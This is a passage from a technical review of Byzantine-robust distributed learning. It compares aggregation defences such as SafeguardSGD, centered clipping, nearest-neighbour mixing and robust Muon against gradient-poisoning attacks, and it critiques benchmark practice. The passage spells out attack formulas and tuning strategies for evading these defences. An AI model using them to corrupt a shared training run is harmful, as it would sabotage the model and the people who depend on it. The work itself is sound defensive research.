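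In their experiments, five of the 15 workers on MNIST and five of the 25 on CIFAR-10 were attackers, using ALIE, Fall of Empires, sign flipping or label flipping. With momentum (β = 0.99), every resilient averaging rule they tested reached about the same accuracy as training without attackers. Without momentum, the attackers could do serious damage, particularly with ALIE. Momentum was not enough on its own. A rule that removes the longest vectors, and doesn't meet the definition of resilient averaging, did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

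Centered clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed in 2021, also relies on worker momentum. The server starts from a guess c, usually the previous round's output, and limits how far any worker can pull the result away from it:

Aggr = c + (1/n) · Σᵢ min(1, τ/‖vᵢ − c‖) · (vᵢ − c).

A worker's vector has its full influence if it is within distance τ of the guess c, and otherwise has the influence of a vector at distance τ. In one such step, f attackers can pull the output away from c by at most fτ/n, which they do by all sending the same distant vector. If every vector is within τ of c, the output is the plain average, and the attackers' f identical vectors have a combined weight of f/n.

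According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, the proof for centered clipping holds only when attackers make up less than 1/9.7 of the workers (at most 2 of 25), and the server must know the variance of the gradients to choose τ. In their tests, centered clipping with momentum (β = 0.99) withstood ALIE much better than without momentum but did far worse against label flipping. It did better with β = 0.9.

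### Why the server needs a memory

Worker momentum carries information from earlier rounds, and a server needs that information to tell a small persistent shift from noise. Suppose 25 workers send one number each. In one case, all are honest, and each sends 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so the true gradient is 0.2. In another, 20 honest workers always send 0 and five attackers always send 1, so the true gradient is 0. In both cases, the server may receive twenty 0s and five 1s, and if it looks only at the current round, it can't tell the cases apart. After 100 rounds, the difference is obvious, because in the first case every worker has sent about twenty 1s, while in the second the same five workers have sent all the 1s.

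SafeguardSGD, the defence of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, keeps this record at the server:

1. It adds up each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one. (In the experiments, these last one epoch and six epochs.)
2. For each window, it picks a worker whose sum is within a threshold of the sums of more than half the workers, as a substitute for the median.
3. It removes any worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold from this one in either window.
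4. It averages the current gradients of the remaining workers.

The threshold grows with the square root of the window's length, more slowly than ALIE's accumulated shift. If the attackers use z = 0.3, for example, their accumulated shift after 100 rounds is 0.3 × 100 = 30 times the length of one round's noise, while the sums of two honest workers are about √200 ≈ 14 times that length apart. With the honest worker's own noise included, an attacker should be a little over twice as far from an honest worker as two honest workers are from each other. Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured distances of 5.3 to 6.3 between honest workers at round 100, and at least 12.5 between an honest worker and an attacker, which agrees well with this estimate. SafeguardSGD had removed every attacker by round 150.

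The experiments used ResNet-20, a standard image-recognition network, with 10 workers, 4 of them attackers. Training on the honest gradients alone reached 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table shows test accuracy (%) under each attack. Krum was tested with only three attackers because it cannot tolerate four.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD, CIFAR-10 | Median, CIFAR-10 | Krum, CIFAR-10 | SafeguardSGD, CIFAR-100 |
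|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE, z = 0.3 | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 68.0 |
| Sign flipping | 92.1 | 22.0 | 70.9 | 68.1 |
| Label flipping | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.5 | 68.8 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 79.3 | 66.4 |
| Gradients multiplied by −0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 28.7 | 60.0 |

The attacks explain only part of the median's low scores. It reached only 31.9% under label flipping, although SafeguardSGD removed no workers under that attack and lost no accuracy. Each worker's batch had only 10 images, and the median may have done badly with such noisy gradients. Under sign flipping, the plain average reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with four attackers, more than the 70.9% that Krum reached with three.

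Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last attack against their own defence, SafeguardSGD. When the attackers multiplied their gradients by −0.6, they stayed below the threshold, so all their gradients entered the average and shortened the expected step to (6 − 2.4)/10, or 36% of its proper length. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. With a factor of −0.7, SafeguardSGD removed some of the attackers in every CIFAR-10 run, and accuracy recovered to 92.1%.

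The length of a defence's memory also matters. An earlier defence for convex problems summed gradients over the whole of training, which let attackers accumulate unused permitted deviation and use it later. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had four attackers behave honestly at first and then send their gradients multiplied by −5 for five epochs. The defence did not detect them, and if the attack came early enough, the network's weights diverged within one epoch. Summing gradients over limited windows prevents this accumulation.

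In theory, SafeguardSGD tolerates any minority of attackers. Like FoolsGold, it compares sums of each worker's gradients, so this guarantee holds only if the same workers are attackers throughout a window. The proof also assumes that all workers draw from the same data, since an honest worker with unusual data would drift away from the others as steadily as an ALIE attacker.

### Mixing gradients from workers with different data

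Momentum averages away the noise in each worker's gradient, but it cannot remove differences between workers' data, because each worker's average settles at its own gradient rather than the shared one. Two methods therefore mix the workers' vectors with each other before aggregation.

In **bucketing**, the server shuffles the n vectors, divides them into small groups, averages each group, and passes the averages to an ordinary aggregation rule. With groups of two, the variance between honest averages is half the variance between honest vectors. However, one attacker contaminates a whole group, so 4 attackers among 17 workers can contaminate 4 of 9 groups.

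Bucketing breaks up repeated vectors because it usually pairs each copy with a different honest worker's vector. A group with one copy of −εv̄ and one honest vector averages about (1 − ε)v̄/2, which still points in the right direction if ε is less than 1. These contaminated averages differ, but they are closer together than the averages of two honest vectors, since half of each is the same −εv̄. The squared distances between them are about half as large, so Krum may still select one of them.

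In **nearest-neighbour mixing**, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself, and then applies the aggregation rule. If the attackers' copies are far from the honest vectors, the n − f vectors nearest to any honest vector are the honest ones, so every honest vector becomes their average, v̄. Since the honest vectors are the majority, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return v̄ exactly.

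Nearby copies are harder to remove. In the earlier Krum example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers send −0.1. Each vector is replaced by the average of the six nearest:

- The three copies of −0.1 and the honest 0 and 0.02 all become −0.023.
- The honest 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 all become 0.217, the honest average.
- The honest 0.14 ends up between these values. (Two of its neighbours are equally far away, so the exact result depends on how the server breaks ties.)

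After mixing, Krum returns −0.023 instead of −0.1. The error is smaller, but the sign is still wrong. The median also returns −0.023, although it would have returned 0.02 without mixing. Mixing has turned two honest vectors into copies of the malicious ones, so any check for duplicates has to happen before mixing.

More generally, if the copies are close enough to be among every vector's nearest neighbours, each mixed vector is the average of f copies and n − 2f honest vectors. Against Fall of Empires, the output is then roughly ((n − 2f) − fε)v̄/(n − f), the same as with Multi-Krum when m = n − f. With 4 attackers among 17 workers, the output points in the same direction as v̄ for any ε below 2.25.

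Allouah and colleagues, who proposed nearest-neighbour mixing for this setting, prove that if a rule is (f, κ)-robust, then with mixing it is (f, κ′)-robust, where

κ′ ≤ 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

This makes the error proportional to the fraction of attackers, which is the best possible order of magnitude. But the bound is lower than κ only if fewer than one worker in nine is an attacker. With 4 attackers among 17 workers, the bound is about 2.5(κ + 1), so the theorem does not explain why mixing helped in the following experiment.

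Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 workers, 4 of them attackers. The data were extremely heterogeneous, and the honest workers used momentum with β = 0.9. The attackers optimised the attack factors for ALIE and Fall of Empires. Without attackers, the model reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives the highest test accuracy (%) during training, averaged over five runs.

| Rule | ALIE | Fall of Empires | Sign flipping | Mimic |
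|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 10.3 | 51.2 | 86.8 |
| Krum with bucketing | 44.8 | 36.1 | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing | 78.3 | 70.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |
| Geometric median | 92.0 | 65.6 | 57.9 | 96.9 |
| Geometric median with bucketing | 39.8 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 97.7 |
| Geometric median with nearest-neighbour mixing | 81.3 | 75.3 | 86.3 | 97.2 |
| Median | 68.7 | 19.5 | 28.0 | 64.0 |
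| Median with bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 94.4 |
| Median with nearest-neighbour mixing | 80.5 | 75.2 | 85.1 | 97.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.2 | 70.0 | 27.5 | 89.8 |
| Trimmed mean with bucketing | 55.9 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 94.4 |
| Trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing | 79.0 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 96.0 |

Both methods largely solve the problem of mimic attacks. Against ALIE, however, bucketing made every rule except Krum worse, probably because 4 contaminated groups out of 9 are almost a majority. (The median and the trimmed mean have identical results with bucketing because dropping the four highest and four lowest of nine averages leaves only the median.)

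Nearest-neighbour mixing was the most consistent defence, but not always the best. The geometric median reached 92.0% accuracy against ALIE without mixing, but only 81.3% with it. Even with mixing, ALIE lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 points and Fall of Empires by 18 to 28. Some of the differences between methods are uncertain. For example, the accuracy of bucketing with the median under Fall of Empires had a standard deviation of 21 points across the five runs.

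### Normalised momentum and Muon

Recent work combines worker momentum with server steps of a fixed length. In normalised momentum, the server aggregates the workers' momentums with a robust rule and divides the result by its length. According to *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), Yang and colleagues first analysed this method in 2024, for workers with the same kind of data, and Bolatov and colleagues extended the analysis to heterogeneous data in 2026.

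Malinovsky and colleagues study Muon, an optimiser that normalises the momentum for each weight matrix as a whole. The momentum matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches space in different directions). Muon removes Σ and takes a step along UVᵀ, which gives all the directions equal size. In practice, it approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications. In the Byzantine-robust version, the server applies a robust rule to the workers' momentums before Muon normalises the result.

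Normalising the aggregate defeats attacks that only shorten it, because the server restores its length. For example, if 12 of 25 workers send −0.1v̄ and the server takes the plain average, the normalised step has its full length and points in the right direction. But if Krum selects −0.1v̄, normalisation turns that short backward step into a full-length one. A method with normalised steps therefore depends even more on an aggregation rule that gets the direction right.

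The convergence proof for Byzantine-robust Muon covers any minority of attackers, provided the aggregation rule's error is at most a fixed multiple of the average distance between honest momentums. In the worst case, this multiple cannot be less than one half, so the guarantee is not tight. With heterogeneous data, an error remains at the end of training, as in the earlier theorems. A variant that estimates gradients at extrapolated points converges faster if the loss is smooth enough, but doesn't remove this error.

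Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 under five attacks, with a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, and under four attacks on a 38-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. Muon reached higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than their versions of ordinary SGD, normalised SGD and sign-based updates, and it predicted the stories better than the two SGD versions. This is encouraging evidence that robust aggregation works with a modern optimiser, but weaker evidence that Muon itself resists attacks, because Muon often trains better than SGD even without attacks. A fairer measure of resistance would be how much accuracy each optimiser loses compared with its own training without attackers.

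### The error that no rule removes

Heterogeneous data leave an error because an honest worker with unusual data can behave exactly like an attacker. Suppose 25 workers are training a model with one parameter x. Five workers have the loss ½(x − 1)² and send the gradient x − 1 in every round. The other 20 have the loss ½x² and send x. There are two possibilities:

- The five are attackers who invented their data. The honest workers all have the loss ½x², and the best model is x = 0.
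- The five are honest, and five of the other 20 are attackers who happen to follow the protocol. The honest workers are then five with the loss ½(x − 1)² and 15 with ½x², and the best model is x = 0.25.

The server receives the same vectors in both cases, in every round, so any model it returns is at least 0.125 from the correct one in one of the two cases. Momentum doesn't help, because these gradients contain no noise and a longer record only repeats the same information. Checking for duplicates doesn't help either, since both groups send identical vectors.

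This lower limit falls if there are fewer attackers or if the workers' data are more alike. If at most one of the 25 workers can be an attacker, instead of five, and one worker has the loss ½(x − 1)², the two best models are 1/24 apart and the unavoidable error is about 0.02. A server with some trustworthy data of its own could reduce the error further, because it could check which of the two losses fits that data.

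## Why are these attacks standard tests, and what does passing them show?

*A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* both appeared in early 2019 and together defeated the median, Krum and Bulyan, which were then among the leading robust rules. After that, a new defence had to withstand both attacks to look like an improvement. In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested worker momentum against only these two attacks, "little" and "empire", which they treated as the state of the art. Farhadkhani and colleagues added sign flipping and label flipping in 2022, and Allouah and colleagues included the mimic attack in 2023.

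Software libraries then made these attacks the default choice. González and colleagues built sign flipping, label flipping, Fall of Empires and ALIE into ByzFL as "canonical" attacks. They name Blades as the closest earlier library but say it was not designed for others to extend, which is a competing team's view. In ByzFL, a single configuration file can define a whole experiment, and adding ALIE to that file takes one line.

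The attacks also take little computation. Each has one formula and one number to set, and the simulator already has the honest gradients that the formula needs. In Malinovsky and colleagues' experiments, the attackers hold no data. By contrast, a backdoor attacker has to train a model, and Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum requires running Krum repeatedly in every round. Researchers can also use the known failures to check new code. If Krum withstands a short −εv̄ with 11 attackers among 25 workers, the attack code may have a bug.

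### One vector, repeated f times

In ByzFL's example code, an attack function takes the honest gradients and returns one vector, which the next step repeats f times. Attackers in such a test send identical gradients because that makes the code simplest, whether or not copying is their best choice against the rule under test. Sending noisy copies or a decoy would take extra code. Malinovsky and colleagues also state that all Byzantine workers send identical copies.

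A defense can pass these tests without being robust. A server that discarded every repeated vector and averaged the rest would get a perfect score against Fall of Empires and ALIE, but a single attacker could still set the model to anything by sending a huge vector.

### What recent papers test

Some recent papers use only one of these attacks. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) tested their defence only against sign flipping. They call this attack "state-of-the-art", although Blanchard and colleagues had used a scaled-up version in 2017. The defence gives workers overlapping pieces of the training data, which brings the honest gradients closer together and should make malicious ones stand out. Sign flipping is an easy test for this defence because a reversed gradient stands out. An ALIE attacker would stay inside the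 smaller spread, and the experiment did not measure how much harm that would still do.

Malinovsky and colleagues used five attacks against their robust version of the Muon optimiser: sign flipping, Fall of Empires with ε = 0.1, ALIE, mimic, and one they call adaptive, in which all the attackers send

u = v̄ − 0.1√h · sign(v̄) ⊙ σ,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. With 20 honest workers, this shifts every coordinate by 0.45 standard deviations against the honest direction. The name is a little misleading, as the formula adapts to the honest gradients but takes no account of the server's rule.

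The table compares several aggregation rules under three of the attacks. It gives Muon's accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten classes, with 5 attackers among 25 workers. In every case, the server first averaged the vectors in random pairs.

| Rule | No attack (%) | Sign flipping (%) | Fall of Empires (%) | Mimic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 88.2 |
| Geometric median | 88.0 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
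| Centered clipping | 76.3 | 69.6 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
| Median | 70.3 | 28.0 | 60.3 | 64.9 |
| Krum | 54.9 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 46.7 |

The server did best without a robust rule. As Malinovsky and colleagues point out, five copies of −v̄ or −0.1v̄ only shorten the plain average, and Muon restores the step to its full length. Reversing the average would take five copies of −εv̄ with ε above 4. A defence can therefore pass these tests without providing any protection, and its result means little unless the plain average fails the same test.

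### One name, several attacks

Two papers that report results for ALIE may have tested attacks of very different strength. The table compares the shifts researchers used with those that Baruch and colleagues' published formula gives for the same numbers of workers.

| Experiment | Workers | Attackers | z used | z from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues, MNIST | 51 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
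| El-Mhamdi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.84 |
| Malinovsky and colleagues | 25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Malkani | 6 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

Malinovsky and colleagues call their setting mild. Their shift is a fifteenth of the one El-Mhamdi and colleagues used with the same number of workers and attackers.

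The zero in the last row is a failure of the formula. With six workers and one attacker, the formula gives s = 4 − 1 = 3, the number of workers needed beyond the attacker's value. The remaining workers' share is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0, so the attacker sends the average. The same happens with any even number of workers and one attacker. Malkani noticed this, excluded those runs from the averages and added an attack with z = 1. A benchmark that applied the formula automatically would count those runs as successful defences.

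A fixed factor may also suit one rule and not another, so ByzFL offers two tuned attacks, Opt-IPM and Opt-ALIE. In each round, the attackers try a range of factors, compute what the server's rule would return for each, and keep the factor that maximises

‖Aggr − v̄‖,

the distance between the aggregate and the honest average. The search changes only the size of the attack. The direction stays fixed, and all the attackers still send the same vector.

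An attack that moves the server's result farther from the honest average can do less harm. Suppose three honest workers send −1, 1 and 6, which average 2, and the server takes the median of their values and two copies of −2ε. With ε = 0.5, the median is −1, which is 3 from the honest average and reverses the step. With ε = −3, the median is 6, which is 4 from the average but keeps the step in the right direction. A search for the largest distance picks ε = −3 if its range includes both values. In Fang and colleagues' results for the trimmed mean, only the directed attack did any harm, which shows how much direction can matter over a whole training run.

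González and colleagues report a case in which tuning did not produce the strongest attack. With 10 honest workers, 2 attackers and extremely heterogeneous data, the trimmed mean did well under Opt-ALIE but badly under the other two attacks in the test.

### What the server knows and how the researchers tune it

Benchmarks usually give the server the number of attackers, f. ByzFL's example passes the true f to the trimmed mean, and Li and colleagues assume that the server has the fraction of Byzantine workers. A wrong value can cause a large error. Suppose six honest workers send 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 11 and two attackers send −65. A trimmed mean set for two attackers drops two values at each end and returns 3. If it is set for one attacker, it drops one value at each end, keeps one copy of −65 and returns about −7.7.

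Defending against attackers who aren't there can also make the model worse. Malkani measured this effect by training without attackers while the server still defended against one. On breast-cancer data from six regions, the model trained with Krum scored 69.0 on a measure of how well it ranks patients by survival, compared with 82.0 for the plain average. Krum selected the smallest region, which had 40 patients, more than four times as often as it would have if it had selected all regions equally often.

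Differences between workers' data can matter as much as the choice of rule. With 8 of 25 workers using Fall of Empires, Malinovsky and colleagues' method reached 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each honest worker had images mostly from a few classes, and 90.1% when the classes were spread fairly evenly. The method's random pairing of workers adds to the difficulty, because eight attackers can contaminate 8 of the 13 groups, a majority.

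The learning rate should be chosen as carefully as the attack factor. Malinovsky and colleagues tried learning rates for each optimiser both without attackers and under Fall of Empires, then kept the rate whose worse result of the two was best. They also used Fall of Empires as a test, so that test no longer showed how the optimisers handle an unfamiliar attack. They used separate validation images, which limits the problem.

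A baseline that trains slowly can also look like a weak defence. In one comparison by Malinovsky and colleagues, Muon reached 88.6% without an attack, and a simpler optimiser that only normalises the length of each layer's update reached 50.8%. When they started both from the same trained model and chose new learning rates, the scores without an attack were 91.4% and 90.8%. Under an attack with five copies of −5v̄, Muon then lost 1.9 fewer points than the simpler optimiser (95% interval 0.6 to 3.3). This is evidence that Muon resists the attack better, but the advantage is far smaller than the first comparison suggests.

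### Adding attackers without removing honest data

A researcher can introduce attackers by converting honest workers or by adding new ones. Converting workers also changes the honest workers' data. In Malinovsky and colleagues' original runs, 25 honest workers shared the training data when there was no attack, but only 20 did when there were five attackers, so each honest worker had more. This may be why centered clipping did better under Fall of Empires than without an attack.

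ByzFL's sample configuration instead keeps 10 honest workers and adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 attackers, so the attackers' share rises from 9% to 29% while the honest workers' data stay the same. Malinovsky and colleagues took a similar approach in later experiments, with 20 honest workers and five additional vectors. In the runs without an attack, these vectors were copies of the honest average.

In a real system, an attacker may well be a former honest worker whose data the others need, so the model can suffer both from losing that data and from the attack itself. Malkani separated these two losses by training a third model without the attacking hospital, with the remaining hospitals processing the same batches as in the other runs. The table shows the results for a heart disease model when the largest of four hospitals, with 41% of the training data, became the attacker. The attack column averages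 several attacks but excludes ALIE.

| Rule | Change from losing the data (points) | Change from the attack (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −8.2 | −7.2 | −15.4 |
| Geometric median | −15.0 | −1.4 | −16.4 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −18.8 |
| Centered clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −20.2 |

The plain average has the best total of the four, but the attack itself clearly damages it the most. The total matters because it is what patients experience, but only the attack column measures what the defence is supposed to prevent.

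Malkani left out ALIE because of how the simulator built it. The attacking hospital computed the mean from all the honest updates, including the one it would have sent itself, so its malicious vector still carried some information from that hospital's data. This could distort the measured damage by up to 24.9 points. A paper in which attackers send "the honest average" should therefore specify whose gradients that average includes.

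### Reducing many runs to one number

ByzFL summarises a defence by its worst-case maximal accuracy:

min over attacks of (max over rounds of test accuracy).

For each attack, the software finds the model's best accuracy at any point in training, and then reports the lowest of these. González and colleagues introduced this measure because many defences do well against the attacks their designers had in mind and badly against others. Taking the lowest score is better than averaging, because good results against four easy attacks can hide a poor result against a hard one.

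Taking the best round is harder to justify. Suppose accuracy rises to 80% and then collapses to 10% under one attack, but rises to 60% and stays there under another. The reported figure is 60%, which comes from the less destructive attack. A server could avoid the collapse by keeping the best model, but it would need trustworthy test data to identify that model. Other researchers use different conventions, so the same training run could get a different score under each. Malkani averages the last three evaluations, while Malinovsky and colleagues mostly choose the round using separate validation images but use the final model in their strongest test.

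"Worst-case" also means the worst only among the attacks in the configuration file. ByzFL's sample file lists two attacks, sign flipping and ALIE, neither of which is tuned.

Average accuracy can hide damage to particular classes or workers. Under the attack that Malinovsky and colleagues call adaptive, Muon's average accuracy over the ten classes was 74.0%, but its accuracy on the worst class was 25.1%, compared with 72.4% without an attack. In Malkani's heart-disease experiments, ALIE with z = 1 was the mildest attack on average. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital was almost unchanged under plain averaging, but fell by 9.5 points under the median.

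### An attack that queries the server's rule

A more demanding test lets the attackers see how the defence reacts. Malinovsky and colleagues did this for the geometric median, again with random pairing, 20 honest workers and five attackers. In every round, the attackers considered four options:

- all send v̄ − √h · sign(v̄) ⊙ σ, a shift of about 4.5 standard deviations in each coordinate;
- all send the same vector with a shift three times as large;
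- start from the larger shift, but give each attacker its own deviation, 1.5 times that of some honest worker;
- all send −5v̄.

The attackers ran the geometric median on each option, using the random pairing that the server was about to use, and chose the one that gave the smallest value of

⟨Aggr, v̄⟩/‖v̄‖².

This measures how far the step goes in the honest direction, and is negative if the step goes backwards. It avoids the weakness of ByzFL's objective, which ignores direction.

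Over six training runs with each rule, final accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median. With the plain average, it fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. The attackers chose their vectors to harm the geometric median in both cases, so the comparison if anything favours the plain average. The fourth option shows why the plain average failed. Five copies of −5v̄ among 25 vectors turn the average into about −0.2v̄, and Muon lengthens this into a full step backwards.

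The result reverses the ranking from the standard attacks, where the plain average had beaten the geometric median every time. The geometric median's earlier accuracy of 78% to 84% under sign flipping, Fall of Empires and mimic therefore guaranteed little about other attacks, even with the same optimiser and the same number of attackers. A better attack could push its accuracy below 36.5%, since these attackers had only four options. However, a real attacker would not normally know the server's random pairing in advance.

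### Are the attackers too weak or too strong?

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) assumes omniscient attackers, as most of the theory does. Such attackers would have no reason to send −0.1v̄ every round regardless of what the server did. A fixed attack is therefore much weaker than the attacks the theorems allow, so surviving it does not confirm that a defence works against omniscient attackers.

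Others object that the attackers are unrealistically strong. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, argues that federated learning in production is highly robust, even with simple, low-overhead defences, when attackers have realistic capabilities. One obstacle is the number of devices an attacker would have to control, since 20% of a million phones is 200,000.

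*Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng et al., 2024) studies attackers who can only corrupt the labels in their own data. It proves that if the workers' data are different enough, the plain average has a smaller error than leading robust rules. A robust rule discards unusual honest gradients along with the malicious ones, and when the attacker's vectors cannot be very large, this may add more error than it prevents.

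Both objections can be right, because the tests give attackers more information than most real attackers would have but let them do very little with it. How realistic the tests are also depends on the system. For example, one compromised hospital in a group of six is already 17% of the workers. ALIE attackers can often work from their own gradients, so experimenters let them see every honest gradient more for convenience than because the attack needs it.

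### A more informative test

Researchers can build a better test mostly from attacks that already exist. With 25 workers, 5 of them attackers, it could work as follows:

1. Fix 20 honest workers, their data and their batches. As a control, add five harmless workers that draw random batches from the same data. Train with the defence and with the plain average, and choose the learning rates on separate runs without any attack from the test.
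2. Replace the five harmless workers with attackers who send exact copies: −εv̄ with ε = 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, ALIE with z = 0.3, 1 and 1.5, and mimic. The two largest values of ε reverse the plain average and the others don't, so the list includes attacks that an undefended server fails.
3. Take the two attacks that harmed the defence most and give each attacker its own noise, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 times as long as the honest noise. If the defence does much worse than with exact copies, it was relying on the repetition.
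4. Tune the attack factor in every round, for both Fall of Empires and ALIE. Do this once for the largest distance from v̄ and once for the smallest inner product with it.
5. Design at least two attacks against whatever the defence relies on, and let the attackers query it. A similarity filter should face a lone attacker, and a filter that looks along one direction should face a decoy. If the server keeps records, the attackers should behave honestly at first.
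6. Repeat the most harmful attack with attackers who see only their own data, and add label flipping. These runs show how much of the damage depends on unrealistic knowledge.
7. Report every attack separately, with the final accuracy, the accuracy on the worst class and for the worst-served honest worker, and the loss relative to the control.

This makes 23 attacks. Testing them with two rules, two levels of heterogeneity and five runs of each combination takes 480 training runs including the controls, slightly more than the 440 that El-Mhamdi and colleagues ran in 2020. A few more runs of the most harmful attack, with 11 attackers and with a server that expects too few attackers, would show how quickly the defence fails outside the conditions its designers assumed.
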